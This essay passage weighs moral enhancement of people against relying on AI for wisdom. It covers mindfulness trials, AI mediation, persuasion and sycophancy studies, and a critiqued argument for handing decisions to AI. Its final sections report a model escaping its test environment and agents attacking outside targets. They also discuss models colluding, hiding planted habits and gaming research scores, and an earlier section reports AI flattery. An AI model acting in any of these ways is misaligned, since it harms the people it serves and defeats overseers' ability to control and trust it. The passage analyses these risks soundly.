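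Where oxytocin does work, it may strengthen people's bias towards their own group. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* cites a meta-analysis in which it increased trust towards group members but not towards outsiders. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* describes experiments in which it made people more hostile to outsiders. A drug with these effects would worsen the bias that Persson and Savulescu want to correct.

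### From a waiting room to a missile base

Lim, Condon and DeSteno (2015), in *Mindfulness and Compassion*, used a more realistic test than a questionnaire. After a three-week course on a mobile app, each participant took the last free chair in a waiting room. An actor on crutches then came in, pretending to be in pain, and the researchers recorded whether the participant gave up the seat.

None of these trials tested people under anything like the pressure on a general who believes that enemy missiles are on their way. The person on crutches was in the room, the sacrifice was small, and nobody had a reason to be afraid. The general cannot see the people he might kill, has only minutes to decide, and may think that holding back would condemn his own country. Compassion for his fellow citizens could even make him more willing to fire.

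The modest averages may understate what training could do. Suppose people's willingness to commit mass murder follows a bell curve, and one person in a million is willing enough to act. If everyone's willingness fell by 0.28 standard deviations, the size of the effect Sun found after a year, only about one person in four million would still be willing enough to act. The residual would fall from 8,000 to about 2,000, which is still above the 1,200 in the first row of the table but is a much larger cut than half.

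This calculation assumes that the most dangerous people would improve as much as everyone else, and there is little reason to expect that. Sun excluded students who were receiving psychiatric treatment or had recently suffered a major trauma, to protect them. Most people in those groups are not dangerous, but the trial can't show how the course affects people in serious distress. The students who dropped out were more often boys and came from poorer families on average. An embittered adult who wants to release a plague is even less likely than those students to finish a course in compassion.

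### How quickly morals have changed before

The British campaign against slavery was fast by the standards of moral reform. In 1787, twelve men in London founded a committee to end the slave trade, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years later. In 1833 Parliament passed a law to abolish slavery in most of the empire, but many of the people it freed had to keep working for their former owners until 1838, so ending slavery in Britain's Caribbean colonies took fifty-one years. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888. Counting from 1787 also understates how long the reform took, because Quakers in Pennsylvania had written a protest against slavery in 1688.

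British reformers persuaded enough voters and politicians to abolish slavery, while revolts by enslaved people made it harder to maintain. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, and the navy pursued slave ships. Ending slavery in the United States took a civil war. This history supports the idea that a change in many people's morals can produce laws that bind the rest. It gives no support to the hope of eliminating such wrongs entirely, since millions of people still do forced labour even though slavery is illegal almost everywhere.

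Opinion can change faster in a single country. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2023. Twenty-seven years is very fast for a change in values, but it is much longer than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain for AI safety.

States can change their behaviour sooner than whole populations change their values. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, yet by 1951, six years after the last one ended, France and West Germany had agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. But this followed Germany's total defeat and occupation, and both countries feared the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, and in December 1987 he and President Reagan signed a treaty to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles. A new leader had helped change a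 superpower's conduct in under three years, much faster than any school programme could. But later leaders could undo the change, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

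## Would advanced AI add to human wisdom or weaken it?

A population may need decades to change its morals, but AI companies release new models every few months. Some supporters of the AI-first strategy hope that AI systems could supply good judgement before people become wiser themselves. Those who put moral development first expect people to use an AI adviser as they use other tools, to get what they already want.

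### Asking for advice first

Some writers use the term *artificial wisdom* for AI systems that substantially increase wisdom in the world, by advising people or acting wisely on their own. By wisdom they mean thinking that avoids large-scale errors, including errors about what to aim for. Alignment doesn't prevent such errors, just as a genie's perfect obedience doesn't prevent its owner from wishing for something terrible. The owner would do better to use the first wish to ask for advice on the others.

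Other proposals would strengthen institutions. An AI negotiating system could learn what two governments care about and search thousands of possible treaties for one that both prefer to no treaty. An AI inspector could help them enforce it. Suppose a government keeps foreign inspectors out of a missile factory because they would learn its designs. Both sides could examine an AI system, seal it and send it in, allowed to report only whether the factory had exceeded an agreed limit. If neither side could tamper with the inspector, rivals would have some of the transparency Wright wants without first having to be on good terms.

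Work on artificial wisdom could also do harm. It might draw researchers away from alignment, and a system that only sounded wise could make leaders less careful. Even good advice could be dangerous, because it would also help tyrants avoid mistakes.

### A machine that looks for agreement

In April and May 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and published their results in 2024. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and another predicted how strongly people would endorse each draft. Participants then criticised a draft, and the machine revised it.

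*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. This was a modest lead, since we would expect about 50 per cent if people had found the two equally good. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the groups also ended up less divided. The machine's designers thought its main advantage was that it could serve many groups quickly and fairly.

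The machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after processing the criticisms, it tended to give minorities extra weight. That may help a group agree, but it also affects whose views count, and the participants had not voted for it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses the critic Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the freedom to reason together. A mediator can increase agreement by finding words vague enough to hide a dispute. For example, two governments could both endorse "responsible" AI weapons but mean opposite things by "responsible".

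People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics don't take part, the remaining participants will find it easier to agree, but their agreement will bind fewer people.

*Habermolt* (2026) also points out that AI can summarise thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and return to the discussion. The paper explores having AI representatives deliberate for them, which would save time. But people who send a representative don't have to listen to their opponents, and listening may be part of what made the groups less divided.

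### Handing over the decisions

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who was visiting the research organisation Forethought, goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), arguing that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The essay argues that AI could be more virtuous than people, because developers can try to make it virtuous, whereas people evolved without that aim. AI could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. The essay adds that every earlier society made terrible moral errors, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants AI systems that keep questioning their own values rather than preserving present ones forever.

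The essay sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- *Alignment.* People have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims.
- *Philosophical aptitude.* The AIs try to find moral truths, sometimes disagree with people, and change their views in response to good arguments.
- *No lock-in.* They remain willing to revise their values.
- *Coherence.* Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which is not true of present systems.
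- *Intelligence.* They are immensely more capable than people before they take over most decisions.
- *Testing.* They have already done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company, and people have spent some time making major decisions in consultation with them.

The first condition is the hardest to check in time. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to find out fairly soon after advanced AI arrives whether they have solved alignment, partly because a misaligned superintelligence would have killed them. But that evidence would come too late to help anyone decide whether to hand over power. The essay's other reason, that researchers are getting better at understanding what goes on inside models, is more useful because it could provide evidence beforehand.

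Many people would object to losing control of their own future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives. But voters can remove a representative, so the essay also calls for a legal process for people to take power back. That would work only if the AIs obeyed the law when it went against them. Another suggestion is a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AIs decide how to use the rest of space. Bentham's Bulldog also replies that conscious digital minds could vastly outnumber humans and might suffer terribly under human rule. This is a serious concern if such minds are possible, but it supports handing control to AIs only if they would treat those minds better.

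Bentham's Bulldog compares letting people veto an advanced AI's decisions to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. We know Carlsen is the better player because he wins, but nobody has a comparable record of results for moral decisions. A government might therefore not know whether its veto would override better judgment or be the last chance to stop a mistake.

The essay also argues that AI advice alone won't be enough, because people tend to ignore unwelcome moral conclusions. If a superintelligence told them that the suffering of wild animals was a huge problem, most would carry on as before. Giving the AI power instead would require the agreement of these same people. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they might agree gradually, as a chief executive hands over to a more able successor, or through a deal in which each side expects the AI to agree with it. At least one side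 would be disappointed and might try to back out.

Even if the plan worked, it would come too late for the earliest dangers. Until AI became far superior to humans, people would have to get through those dangers themselves, with AI as an adviser at most.

### No way to check the answers

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argues that AI first speeds up the activities that people understand best. Calculation, chess and mathematical proof were early successes because people know what a correct result looks like. Dai expects moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit, since people hardly know how to recognise a right answer about their own values.

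Training can make this difference worse. Developers have a model produce many answers, score them, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. A program can check every line of a formal proof, but a person or another model has to score writing about what we owe to future generations, so the training rewards whatever convinces the judge. In the online discussion of MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), Dai warned that it may be easier for an AI to exploit human judgement than to make real progress.

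If Dai is right, AI could widen the gap between power and wisdom even if every system were aligned. Suppose AI made weapons research ten times faster and moral philosophy only twice as fast. After five years, people would have fifty years' worth of new weapons and ten years' worth of new moral thought.

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives several replies. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so an AI that was good at it could progress very quickly. (Dai also thinks it plausible that AI could speed up philosophy more than sciences that have to wait for experiments.) People also seem to know things they can't check directly, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago. Evolution did not select our ancestors for philosophical ability, but some of it came with general intelligence, and the same might happen with AI. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 per cent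 chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

The essay also describes two ways of building such a system. One, the "escalating ladder", relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers would judge the first AIs on the quality of their reasoning, those AIs would judge the next generation, and so on. But small errors could add up. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of choosing a real improvement over something that only looks like one, the chance that ten in a row choose correctly is about 60 per cent. A later generation might correct an earlier mistake, unless it had inherited that mistake.

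In the other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, some relying more on intuition and others on simplicity. They would test them on questions in mathematics, science and forecasting whose answers people can check, then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best. The tests would expose a system that was careless with evidence, but they might not expose one that started from bad values, since bad values don't prevent accurate forecasts. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may not be enough without the right moral intuitions.

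An AI could be useful without solving any of the deep problems in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models as better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. A government could benefit from an AI adviser that noticed bad arguments, even if philosophers never agreed on a theory of ethics.

Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. In the discussion of the piece, a reader asked what would happen if AIs surpassed people in most fields but remained poor or distorted philosophers, and thought it would then be too late to stop.

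The philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are testing what AI can do by running a contest with $11,000 in prizes, announced in *AI philosophy competition*. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. A good entry would be encouraging, but the contest is still subject to Dai's problem, because the judges can reward only what they recognise as good.

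### How a helpful system could corrupt values

Dai has a second worry, which doesn't depend on AI being bad at philosophy. Image-recognition programs can work well on ordinary photographs but fail badly on unusual ones, or ones that somebody has altered slightly to fool them. Dai suspects that human values have similar weaknesses. An aligned AI might give people new powers faster than their moral ideas could adapt, or invent pleasures much more addictive than today's video games. If somebody sincerely asked it for the best argument about how to live, it might find one that was extremely persuasive but wrong.

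People have some protection against this. They can reason about their intuitions and notice when an argument leads to an absurd conclusion, and they have managed to live in cities and fly aeroplanes with minds that evolved for neither. But reasoning and intuition can also fail together, as when members of a cult feel certain and have an answer to every objection.

Dai also argues that deliberate manipulation is easier to automate than defence. A manipulator can measure success by whether the target's opinions or behaviour have changed. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and there is no agreed test for that.

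### Better than champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

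The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

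Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. The AI's lead was smaller with people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. Knowing more about a subject therefore seems to protect people only slightly against being persuaded by an AI.

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost immediately, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, but it still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead disappeared.

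These results are good evidence about short text conversations. The researchers measured opinions straight after each chat, and unlike voters in an election, participants did not hear the other side argue back. We also can't judge from the size of a shift whether the new opinion is wiser. People who change their minds after learning more facts may be reasoning well, but if the system makes more claims than they can check, they depend on the honesty of whoever runs it.

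Persuasion can also serve moral ends. In the final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, but researchers found no reliable increase in generosity in the trials of mindfulness training. AI might therefore spread generous behaviour much faster than lessons can, but using it this way would raise Russell's question about who should control the benevolence drug.

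### Flattery and lost practice

An adviser can weaken people's judgement just by agreeing with them. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI. Participants who got flattering replies became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering AI more highly and were more willing to use it again.

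That preference gives companies a reason to sell flattery. If developers train a model on users' ratings and users like agreement, the model will learn to agree. The harm may be small in a private quarrel. But a president who asked an AI whether a rival's proposal was sincere would need it to tell him if he had misread the proposal, and a model that flattered him might make him less able to understand the other side.

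Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's answers to ethical dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those in *The New York Times*'s column "The Ethicist". These ratings don't show that the answers were right. In a 2023 experiment, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice still influenced people's judgements, and they underestimated how much.

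People may also lose skills that they stop practising. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop. Finding growths is also very different from making moral decisions. But if moral judgement works in the same way, people who relied on AI for years would become worse at noticing its mistakes. Both the hand-off plan and the escalating ladder need people who can judge AI well at the start.

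### Can people prepare in time?

Dai thinks defending people against AI persuasion may require solving *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, and that this could take several decades. MacAskill replied that aiming for a complete solution is a mistake, and that we should ask how much good each measure is likely to do. He thinks extra time has sharply diminishing returns, so extending a burst of AI progress from six months to a year would help at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty.

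He would also start training AI to work on these problems months earlier than companies otherwise would, and make sure leaders pay attention to the results. Dai asked what would happen if leaders couldn't trust those results, or if people got different answers from different AIs.

Dai also disputed the diminishing returns, because several problems may all need solutions. Suppose the chance of solving one problem after *x* extra years is

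*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10)

If there are four such problems and they are independent, the chance of solving them all is *f*(*x*)^4.

| Extra years | One problem solved | All four solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

For one problem, the second decade adds only half as much as the first, but for all four it adds slightly more. The function is only an illustration, but it shows what Dai and MacAskill disagree about. Dai has a good case for a long delay if a partial solution is worth little, while MacAskill's preference for early, practical work makes more sense if solving three of the four problems would prevent most of the harm. Flattery seems to fit the second case, because a company that makes its model flatter people less does some good even if nobody ever solves metaphilosophy.

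### Can people trust the present systems?

The incidents that prompted calls to slow AI down in 2026 are a reason to doubt that advanced AI would add to human wisdom. Heath reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, and Amodei wrote in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being instructed to.

A model can give sensible advice about respecting other people's property and still break into a computer when that helps with its task, so neither case shows that these models would give bad moral advice. Anyone choosing an AI to make decisions would have to test how it behaves as well as what it advises, including when breaking the rules would help with its task.

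One proposed safeguard for a hand-off also depends on keeping models under control. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require models from several companies to agree on a plan, with investigators checking that the models don't collude. But if a company can't reliably keep one model inside a test environment, investigators may find it hard to confirm that several models have had no contact with one another.

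OpenAI noticed the escape and responded by moving resources to safety before releasing the model. That fits Agar's hope that developers will deal with the failures they can see, but we can't know from this case how many failures nobody noticed.

AI companies hope that AI can do much of the remaining alignment research itself. Thousands of automated researchers might complete years of work in a few months. Some of that work is easy to check. Suppose human researchers train 100 models to hide a bad habit, and an automated researcher builds a detector that catches 95 of them without flagging any harmless ones. The detector clearly works on that kind of habit, but it might miss one that arose by accident and that nobody had thought to plant.

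Dai's objection therefore applies to alignment as well as to moral philosophy. Automated researchers should progress fastest where people can score the results, and much more slowly on questions about how a system would behave once it had real power. They might also learn to raise their scores without solving the problem. Human researchers could keep some tests secret and repeat the most important experiments themselves, but these checks would slow the work, and competing companies would be tempted to skip them.
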